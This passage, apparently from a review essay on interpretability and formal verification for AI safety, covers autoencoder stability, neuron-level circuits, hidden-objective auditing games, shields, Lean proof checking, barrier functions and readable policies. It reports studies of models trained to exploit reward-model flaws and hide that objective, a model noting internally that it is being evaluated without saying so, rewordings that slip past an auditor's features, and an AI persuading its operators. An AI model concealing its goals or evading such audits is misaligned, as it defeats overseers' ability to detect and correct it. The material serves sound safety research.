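| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

For the GPT-2 autoencoder, an index of 0.27 means that about 8 or 9 of the top 20 features remained after one word was replaced with a synonym, and 0.05 means that about 2 remained after a rephrasing. Averaged over all layers, its overlap was 0.37 for one synonym and 0.13 for a rephrasing. GPT-2's transcoder was much more stable than its autoencoder, but the other models did not show this pattern. These figures come from attacks that search for a bad case, so the true worst case could be lower.

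Ladner and Althoff's main example is a safety auditor who uses features to screen the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight most active features at the word "culture" concerned biology, such as cell processes and mold growth. Ladner and Althoff then searched through blends of the model's internal numbers for rewordings of the request, such as "somebody" for "someone", and found a blend where all four biology features dropped out of the top eight. An auditor who relied on those features might let the request through, but the blend may not correspond to any actual sentence.

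Ladner and Althoff also measured faithfulness, because an autoencoder can have stable features and still be useless. One that always reported the same harmless features would have a perfect overlap. They call an autoencoder δ-equivalent to the model if, for every list of internal numbers in an allowed set, it rebuilds each number to within δ. For a transcoder, they compare its output with that of the MLP it replaces. They used the verifier CORA to prove an upper limit on the smallest such δ, and searched for bad cases to find a lower limit.

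For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the proven δ was typically below 1. Rewordings changed the model's internal numbers by about that much, so the error was about as large as the effect an auditor would want to study. Both limits rose in later layers, until the researchers doubted that any meaningful interpretation was possible. Because the lower limit rose too, the verifier's loose bounds cannot fully explain the increase. Transcoders generally did worse than autoencoders, probably because imitating an MLP is harder than copying an input.

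Ladner and Althoff fine-tuned GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder to reduce the verifier's bound on its error, much as certified training does for classifiers. The proven δ fell by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder also used 81% fewer features at a time, 13.9 on average. However, the verifier could still guarantee survival under every allowed change for only two or three of the top 20 features.

Some of this instability comes from the model. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token for 21% of the single-synonym rewordings, and a faithful reading tool should show different features when the model computes something different. The overlap figures alone therefore cannot show how much of the instability comes from the tools. The certified error is stronger evidence against the tools because it compares the tool and the model on the same internal numbers, but it covers only one layer at a time.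 To combine the layer-by-layer proofs into a guarantee for all of GPT-2, the researchers would need to verify larger sets of internal numbers, about five times larger at layer 6.

### Neurons that turned out to be readable

If replacement networks are unfaithful, researchers might do better to study the original neurons after all. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about 459,000 MLP neurons. They studied sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete" and not with "managers". To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to average values and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained:

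faithfulness = (circuit − baseline)/(full model − baseline)

The baseline is the preference that remains when every component is set to its average value. If the preference for the right verb is 5 points in the full model, 4.6 with the circuit alone and 1 at baseline, the faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9.

Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons that were nearly perfectly faithful, as faithful as sparse autoencoder circuits of similar size. They achieved this by examining the hidden units inside each MLP and using a better method to estimate each neuron's influence. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, which requires circuits about 100 times larger.

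The team then repeated the Dallas example. Their method picked out 257 influential neurons. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing just one "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions, but changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer. The team acknowledges that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they counted connections as well as neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

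Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main function. Another 7% had two related functions, and only 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata attributes much apparent polysemanticity, where a neuron seems to have several unrelated functions, to neurons taking on new functions related to their existing ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think these functions were unrelated.

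The 90% figure depends on where an auditor draws the line between one job and two, and on how many weak activations the auditor counts. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against reading too much into any single score. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more precise tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. Using only this description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

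Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in that model's expert layers raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, so Tigges and colleagues argue that weak activations matter little. But the 2.9% is an average over ordinary text. A weak activation that matters for one prompt in a million would barely affect that average, even if it could make the model violate a safety requirement.

Researchers at Anthropic examined what neurons do to a model's output as well as what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" in two seemingly unrelated sets of prompts, some about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and others about who wrote the fourth Gospel.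 Still, making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which shows that facts were spread out.

A network can be hard to read even if its individual neurons are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep prediction error from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it needed about twenty times as many.

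Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need to compress information is greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If this is right, a person could understand what each neuron does and still have trouble following the signals it sends to later layers.

### Transformers trained with few weights

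Designers can also train a model to have simpler circuits. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero throughout training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections for a person to follow.

They trained these models on Python code and tested them on simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. The model can still do the task when everything else in the network is deleted.

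Across the team's tasks, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error. But the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable ordinary ones, and the team did not know how to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The extra computation rules the method out for a leading language model, although a small sparse model might help researchers recognise similar circuits in larger models.

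### Audits with a known answer

Investigators of an ordinary model never know whether they have missed something, but in an auditing game the answer is known, because one group plants a secret in a model for other groups to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model the hidden objective of earning high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. They trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws and to conceal its objective. The model also exploited some of the remaining flaws, which it had encountered only in the documents.

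Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and did not find it.

This result shows that an audit can uncover a concealed objective, but it doesn't show how much reading the model's internals helped. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, and the lack of either could explain its failure. The invented documents in the training data described the flaws that the model exploited, so a text search alone could provide a strong clue. Since only one team lacked this access, skill or luck may also have mattered.

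Later experiments replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. In 2025, Anthropic gave an agent the same hidden-objective model, and the agent found the objective in 13% of its attempts. Combining the findings of many attempts raised this to 42%.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave auditing agents a new tool for reading activations, the lists of numbers a network computes internally. One language model describes a list in English, and a second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. On a benchmark with an intentionally misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents with the baseline tools. They could also succeed without access to the training data, which was one of the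 confounding factors in the game with four teams. The tool also revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being evaluated but did not mention it in its output. Other methods corroborated these findings.

These descriptions are easy to read, but training rewards them for helping the second model rebuild the numbers, not for being true. A partly false description might still serve that purpose well, so an auditor should treat each one as a lead to check.

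*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, found less benefit from access to a model's internals. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including secret political loyalties. An investigating agent did best with tools that sent varied prompts to the model and examined its replies. Tools for reading internals sometimes helped, but several that performed well on their own did not improve the agent's investigations. The method used to plant a behaviour also affected how easily the agent found it, so success on one set of planted behaviours may not carry over to a flaw that arises by accident.

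An auditor who has an earlier version of a model can compare the two versions neuron by neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did this with a fine-tuned model and its original, and used the differences to find hidden behaviours. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which testing only the models' answers could easily miss. For detecting harmful text, the neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so access to internals does not always help.

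### Go programs with an unnoticed weakness

KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go, is stronger than any human player, but it had a serious weakness that went unnoticed through millions of games. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to defeat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although it played poorly against people.

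The winning strategy is to lure KataGo into building a ring of connected stones, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. The strategy is simple enough for a person to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without computer help.

The researchers found this weakness by playing against the network, without first understanding its weights. Once they knew about it, they still could not easily fix it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained a new attacker against each:

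| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions that contain the known attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different architecture, the vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but none withstood an attacker trained to beat that particular defence. Variants of the ring strategy still worked after KataGo had trained on thousands of examples of it. So the program had probably learned to recognise those examples without learning the general rule that a ring of stones, like any other group, needs empty points next to it. These experiments show that a record of excellent play can be misleading. They are weaker evidence about interpretability, because nobody has shown that carefully examining KataGo's weights would have revealed the weakness sooner.

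### Turning explanations into proofs

A correct explanation of a network should make it easier to prove how the network behaves. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this on 151 small transformers trained to return the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible lists. A computer can check them all, but the number of possible lists grows exponentially with their length.

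Suppose an engineer finds that a network gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies whatever it attends to. If the network puts at least 0.7 of its attention on the largest number, that number gets a score of at least 0.7, and all the others together get at most 0.3. Even if the rest of the network changes each score by up to 0.1, the largest number still scores at least 0.6, and any other number scores at most 0.4. For a given largest number and runner-up, the worst case is a list with three copies of the runner-up, so the engineer needs to check only 2,016 pairs of different numbers.

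This example is simplified, but the proofs of Gross and colleagues save work in a similar way. They compared 102 proof strategies by the length of the proofs and how much accuracy they guaranteed. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave better guarantees. A proof can therefore test an explanation, since a wrong explanation will not produce a good guarantee.

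The main obstacle was the part of the network that no explanation covered. In the example, the engineer allowed for an error of 0.1 without knowing its cause. A larger network has many such errors, and if they are all assumed to point in the worst direction, a proof soon guarantees nothing. The errors usually partly cancel, but proving this requires explaining them too.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents a method for proving properties of circuits in image classifiers. Ordinary methods check that a circuit reproduces the network's outputs on sampled images. In this method, a verifier analyzes the circuit and the full network together and tries to prove that they agree on every image in a small region. The method can also prove that they agree when the internal values outside the circuit vary within a given range, and that the circuit has no unnecessary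 parts.

These circuits had much stronger guarantees than circuits found by sampling, but the guarantees hold only locally, and proving that a circuit can leave out a unit is still hard in the worst case.

### Whether understanding has made systems safer

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a complete understanding of neural networks, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that it has shifted substantially towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. The team now concentrates on noticing misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, so reading its output reveals less.

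Investigators already use interpretability to work out why a model misbehaved, and even a partial explanation can be valuable for this if other evidence confirms it. Ruling out all misbehaviour is much harder, because an investigator would have to know that the explanation left out no important mechanism.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field to assess whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They see promise in editing a model's knowledge, steering its behaviour and monitoring its internal activity, and they argue that behavioural tests alone can miss deception. But they consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that other safety measures miss, and they warn that a partial or incorrect explanation can create false confidence. They treat mechanistic interpretability as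 one method to combine with behavioural tests, and they consider it an open problem to determine when mechanistic understanding is necessary.

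## Experiments on combining networks with other methods

An engineer can leave a network unexplained and have a simpler program check what comes out of it. The program might check each action before a machine carries it out, or each finished output, such as a proof. It might also check an argument about the closed loop, which is the network together with the surroundings it acts on. People then no longer have to trust the network, but they still have to trust other things:

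| What a program checks | Method | What people must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Each action, while the system runs | Shield or backup controller | The sensors, the model of what an action can lead to, and the rule |
| Each output, before anyone uses it | Proof checker | The checker and the statement of the problem |
| The closed loop, before the system runs | Barrier or Lyapunov function | The model of the surroundings, the description of what is dangerous, and the verifier |

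### A shield for a car

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a fixed obstacle and can brake at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m

A network chooses an action every half second, and the shield allows the action only if the car could still stop before the obstacle afterwards. At 40 m from the obstacle, the network chooses to hold the car's speed. This would leave 30 m, which is enough to stop, so the shield allows it. The network then chooses to hold the speed again, but this would leave only 20 m, so the shield brakes instead, and the car stops 5 m short of the obstacle. The calculation does not involve the network's weights, so it is equally easy for a network with a hundred weights or a trillion.

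Many rules have no such simple formula. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield from a rule written in temporal logic and a coarse model of the agent's surroundings. The model lists what could happen after each action, but not how likely it is. An algorithm treats the rule and the model as a game between the agent and its surroundings. It marks every state that breaks the rule as lost, then every state where every action could lead to a lost one, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The shield then allows exactly those actions that cannot lead to a lost state.

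Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. If it opened at 94 litres, the tank could be full three seconds later, so the shield blocks opening it above 93 litres. If it closed at 3 litres, the tank could be empty three seconds later, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. The game has 602 states, and a desktop computer produced the shield in less than a second.

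A shield can give the network a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the network chooses it. Replacing actions also works for a network that has finished training, but the shield must then stay in place permanently, because the network may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries out actions and training favours those that earn a reward. A simulated car learning to drive round a block never crashed with a shield, but was still crashing at the end of training without one. In the video game Seaquest, a shield enforced two rules about when a submarine must surface, without lowering the network's score. The network received only the screen image, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A shield on a real vehicle would have to get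 such information from sensors.

### When the shield's assumptions are wrong

Suppose the car's brakes are worn and deliver only 6 m/s². It now needs 33 m to stop, but the shield still uses a stopping distance of 25 m and starts braking at 30 m, so the car hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. If instead the brakes are good but the distance sensor reads 10 m too long, the car starts braking 20 m from the obstacle and hits it at about 9 m/s.

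Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) tested outdated assumptions of this kind in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*. Their simulated vehicle had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles, while a shield kept it farther from each obstacle than its braking distance. The team trained the networks with one mass and braking force, then changed these values without updating the shield. The vehicle collided mainly when its brakes were weaker or it was heavier. Updating the shield's values eliminated collisions across the tested range without retraining the networks, although the shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak. A shield is therefore easy to repair, but someone has to notice the change and measure the new values.

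Robots that rely on cameras get much weaker protection. *CarryOn* (2026) reports tests of a shield on π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. The shield reduced the share of episodes with a safety violation from 71.1% to 22.7%, which is still far from a guarantee of safety. Training the model on safe demonstrations left violations in 52.6% of episodes.

Checking also takes time. In the same experiments, perception took 171 ms on average, the robot model 48 ms and the shield's geometric check 21 ms. If these steps ran one after another in the example above, the car would travel almost 5 m before the shield could act, and the shield would have to add that to the stopping distance.

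"Safe" can therefore mean different things. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that hold in a simplified model, guarantees that hold for disturbances up to a stated size, and results from hardware tests alone. It argues that these should not all be called "safe" without qualification.

### The cost in performance

A shield sometimes blocks actions that would have earned rewards. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) measured this in five small simulated worlds in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In one of them, an agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. The shield normally allows an action only if the agent could then stay safe for a set number of steps with at least 95% probability. Most of the shields were given the possible moves and estimated their probabilities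 from experience. For comparison, one shield was given the true probabilities.

| Shield | Steps it looks ahead | Reward | Chance of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Estimated probabilities | 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Estimated probabilities | 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| Estimated probabilities | 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Estimated probabilities | 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |
| True probabilities | 100 | 19.86 | 4.5% |

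The unshielded agent almost always crashed, although training penalised crashes heavily. With the true probabilities, the shield cut the risk to 4.5% but reduced the reward by about a third. With estimated probabilities, reaching similar safety reduced the reward by almost three quarters. Much of the lost performance was therefore due to poor knowledge of the surroundings, because the shield has to block an action when the estimates are too uncertain to show whether it is dangerous.

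A shield can be useless if it looks too few steps ahead. In another of the worlds, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. Shields that looked 75 or fewer steps ahead let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes ended badly. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead, no episodes ended badly.

Rules that allow some risk cause a further problem because small risks add up. If each action has a 1% chance of causing a crash, the chance of at least one crash in 100 actions is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard shields for such rules judge each action separately, so they do not keep the total risk below the limit.

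They also proved that no shield can always enforce a risk limit without interfering with some policies that already meet it. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent down one of two roads, each with a safe turn and a fatal one, and the limit is a 50% risk of death. A policy that takes the fatal turn only after heads meets the limit, and so does one that takes it only after tails. A shield that leaves both policies alone must allow the fatal turn on both roads, so an agent that always takes it would certainly die. Heck and colleagues built shields that guarantee the limit by tracking earlier choices, but these have to block some acceptable policies.

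Verification can reduce how often a shield interferes. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a method that proves for which inputs a network's actions are safe, then applies the shield only to the remaining inputs. In its tests, there were no violations and the shield rarely overrode the network. *LabGuard* (2026) also reports few interventions, at most 0.5%, for monitors compiled from written laboratory rules. However, the safety layer recorded the violations in its main tests, so an accident that no rule described would probably not have counted.

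### Backup controllers

A shield needs a safe action to substitute when it rejects the network's choice. Runtime assurance provides a complete second controller for this purpose. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes it as pairing a high-performance but uncertified controller with a verified one, and switching to the verified one whenever safety is at risk. Engineers can then use a network for its performance and verify only a simpler controller and the switching rule.

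The system must switch to the backup while recovery is still possible. In the car example, a backup that takes control 20 m from the obstacle cannot prevent a crash, however well engineers have verified it. The backup must also suit the machine. A robot arm can often stop and lock its joints, but an aircraft in flight needs a backup that can keep it flying.

*Towards Safe World Models* recommends that safety layers use at least partly independent evidence. If a network and its shield both rely on the same camera, neither can detect an obstacle that the camera misses. A separate radar could detect it, but people would then have to trust the radar.

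### Proofs that a computer checks

The Lean proof checker lets people use a network that is often wrong. A language model writes a proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean checks every step. If only one attempt in a thousand is correct, the system can still find a proof, and the 999 failures waste only time and computation.

For example, suppose a language model must prove that the sum of two even numbers, a = 2m and b = 2n, is even. It has to supply a whole number k such that a + b = 2k. If it proposes k = m + n, Lean accepts the proof after confirming from the rules of arithmetic that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Lean rejects a proof that uses k = m × n, however convincing the model's English explanation is, because the equation does not follow from those rules.

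In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude used Lean for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code but no paper. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The code has about 17 million lines. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, endorsed the proof the next day.

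The Chinese science-news site 科学网, in *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), lists what they checked:

- The code uses Mathlib's standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had already reviewed repeatedly.
- Dozens of researchers compiled the code without errors and obtained identical proof files.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in the code matches the standard statement, in case the code had proved something else.
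- Lean's own checker and several independent ones accepted every step. Two of the independent checkers come with formal proofs of their own correctness.

None of these checks required anyone to understand Claude's weights, or even the proof. Alpöge and Claude also produced a version in ordinary mathematical prose but did not publish it. It is more than 250,000 pages long and would take about 17 months to read at one page a minute for eight hours a day. The checks do not explain why the hypothesis is true, which mathematicians will want to know, but mathematicians can already rely on the result.

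The organisations endorsed only the classical hypothesis, although Alpöge's code also includes a proof of a more general result. A proof checker establishes only the exact statement it is given, so people still need to read that statement carefully, even if they skip the 17 million lines that follow.

This approach works wherever a program can recognise a correct answer. A program can easily check a completed sudoku, the factors of a large number or a timetable for clashes, and it can check a proof that software meets its specification. It cannot check a medical diagnosis or legal advice in the same way. It also cannot tell from a car's steering command alone whether the command is safe, because that depends on how the car and the road respond.

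### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function is a way to prove in advance that a controller will never steer a system into an unsafe state. Its value is zero or negative wherever the system may start and positive wherever the system would be unsafe. If no step can turn a zero or negative value positive, the system can never reach an unsafe state.

Suppose a network keeps a car in its lane. The car starts within 1 m of the centre, and the edge of the road is 2 m from the centre. Let x be the car's distance from the centre, and suppose that the network at least halves this distance at every step. Then B(x) = x − 1 is a barrier function:

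- At the start, x is at most 1, so B is at most 0.
- At the edge of the road or beyond, x is at least 2, so B is at least 1.
- After a step, B is at most x/2 − 1, which is less than half its previous value, (x − 1)/2.

The last condition means that if B is zero or negative now, it will be negative after every later step, so the argument covers a drive of any length.

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls with every step. In the lane example, x is a Lyapunov function. It at least halves with every step, so a car that starts 1 m from the centre is within 1 mm of it after ten steps.

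The assumption that the network always halves the distance is the hard part to prove. For a condition like this, a verifier must consider every possible state, the network's action there and the car's response, and evaluate the barrier function before and after the step. Engineers often use a second network as the barrier function because they cannot find a suitable formula. They train this network, search for a state that violates one of the conditions, add that state to the training data and repeat until a verifier finds no violations. The version of the VNN-LIB language that Roy and colleagues describe can express such a condition in a single query if the equations of motion use only basic arithmetic.

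So far, this works for systems with few variables. In 2024, Lujie Yang, Hongkai Dai and colleagues trained controllers together with Lyapunov functions and verified them with α,β-CROWN. One of their systems was a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane and whose state is described by six numbers. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026), Lv, Wang and colleagues studied barrier functions for four small control problems. Two of these were standard exercises with two variables each: driving a weak car up a hill and controlling a pendulum. Finding the original barrier functions took 10 to 21 minutes.

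Lv and colleagues then placed five new obstacles in each system, one after another. A new obstacle invalidates the old proof, because the barrier function may be negative where the obstacle now stands. Retraining the controller and barrier function from scratch did not succeed within two hours for any obstacle after the first, and on the pendulum it did not succeed even for the first. Changing them only in a box around each new obstacle worked every time. The first repair took up to 16 minutes, but most later ones took between 11 and 85 seconds. After five obstacles, the controllers earned 16.2% less reward on average than the original ones.

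The team also compared the repaired controllers with a shield over 200 runs. When one of the problems had three new obstacles, the repaired controller succeeded in every run and the shield in 97%. The repairs took 96 seconds of computation in total and the shield took 573, because the shield had to intervene again whenever the controller approached an obstacle. Lv and colleagues consider shields better suited to obstacles that soon disappear.

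The method checks the conditions at the points of a grid and adds a safety margin for the gaps between them. With 100 points per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points, but one with six needs a trillion. The proof also assumes that the equations of motion are exact and that the robot's sensors have located each new obstacle correctly.

Engineers can monitor a barrier function after deployment in case these assumptions fail. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) presents a monitor that evaluates the function at every step and accumulates statistical evidence that the function no longer holds. The monitor needs no model of the surroundings, and each evaluation took 0.42 milliseconds on a robot arm. When the monitor raises an alarm, the arm stops and locks its brakes, which leaves the task unfinished. In some tests, such as a drawer-opening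 task with a 25-newton force, the arm left the safe region within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence to raise the alarm.

### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) to seek similar guarantees for far more capable AI systems. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
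- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The shielded car is a very small version of this. Its world model is the braking formula, its specification is "never touch the obstacle", and the proof shows that braking with at least 25 m left always stops the car in time. For more complicated systems, the guarantee could be a limit on a probability, such as a chance of serious harm below one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that highly capable systems need such guarantees because tests cover only a sample of situations.

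The most serious objection concerns the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to models of the world, not to the world itself, and that nobody has accurate enough models for the threats that matter most. For example, proving that a new molecule is harmless would require a model of the human body that covers every way the molecule might act.

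Supporters reply that a world model need not predict exactly what will happen, as long as it includes everything that might. The model used by the car's shield could include any braking deceleration from 5 to 8 m/s². The guarantee would then still hold if worn brakes delivered only 6 m/s², but the shield would have to allow 40 m for stopping instead of 25 m, and so would often brake unnecessarily. This is a good solution for brakes, whose behaviour varies within a narrow range, but it seems much less promising for a human body or an economy, where a model that included everything possible might rule out every useful action.

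Critics also doubt that anyone can specify "harm", for the same reasons that make deception hard to specify. One reply is to start with narrow tasks such as balancing an electricity grid, where engineers already have models and numerical limits. That would be useful, but it would leave out the general-purpose systems that cause the most concern.

Another objection is that verifiers cannot handle networks as large as current language models. Supporters answer that they need not verify the network. An untrusted AI could submit a proof with each plan it proposes, and a small trusted program could check the proof, as Lean does for mathematics. In 2024, it was doubtful whether an AI could write proofs long enough for this. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis has largely removed that doubt, at least for problems that people can state precisely.

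A capable AI might also cause harm through something the world model omits, for example by persuading the people who operate it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest comparing the model's predictions with what happens and switching to a safe mode when the two disagree. The robot-arm experiment illustrates a weakness of this plan, since the harm may occur before any disagreement appears. Independent backups can reduce that risk but cannot remove it if they rely on the same incomplete model.

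Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding work on the proposal in 2024 through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Since then, AI has made it much easier to produce proofs, but building world models remains a bottleneck. Lv and colleagues had exact equations for their systems. Brorholt and colleagues used shields that had to learn part of their model, but they still started from a complete list of possible moves in worlds with at most 2,000 states.

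## Experiments on policies that people can read

A shield can stop a car from hitting an obstacle without anybody knowing why the network chose to hold its speed. Engineers can also replace the network with a decision tree or a short program whose rules a person can read. This is extra work, so it has to offer something that testing and shielding do not. Supporters claim that a readable policy lets people

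- prove a property for every situation,
- find a wrong rule before it causes harm,
- repair the policy by editing it,
- predict what it will do in new situations, and
- work out who is responsible for a bad decision.

Researchers either train a readable policy from the start or train a neural network first and then fit a readable policy that imitates it. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 54 works that take the first approach and 34 that take the second. Half of the imitations are decision trees.

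### Checking a tree with three leaves

Suppose the car from the shield example travels at up to 20 m/s, brakes at 8 m/s² and chooses an action every half second. This tree controls it:

if the obstacle is less than 40 m away: brake
otherwise, if the speed is below 18 m/s: accelerate at 4 m/s²
otherwise: hold the speed

An engineer wants to prove that if the car can stop before the obstacle now, it can still stop after the next action. Each leaf of the tree covers one region of distances and speeds, so the proof needs three checks:

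| Region | Action | Why the car can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 m | Brake | The car is already doing what the stopping distance assumes |
| 40 m or more, under 18 m/s | Accelerate | It travels less than 10 m and stays below 20 m/s, so it has over 30 m left and needs under 25 m |
| 40 m or more, 18 to 20 m/s | Hold speed | It travels at most 10 m, so it has at least 30 m left and needs at most 25 m |

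The three regions include every possible distance and speed. The property still holds after each action, so the proof covers a drive of any length, as a proof using a barrier function would. A network with one layer of 300 ReLUs could divide the same two inputs into about 45,000 regions.

If the first line used 30 m instead of 40 m, the third check would fail. At 30 m and 20 m/s, the car would hold its speed and then have 20 m left, but it would need 25 m to stop. An engineer can find this mistake by reading the tree, without driving the car. Changing the number to 35 m fixes it, and repeating the three checks confirms the fix. Like the shield, the proof still depends on the brakes delivering 8 m/s².

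### How VIPER extracts a tree from a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a method that trains a tree to imitate a network. It works as follows:

1. Run the trained network and record each situation and the action the network chose.
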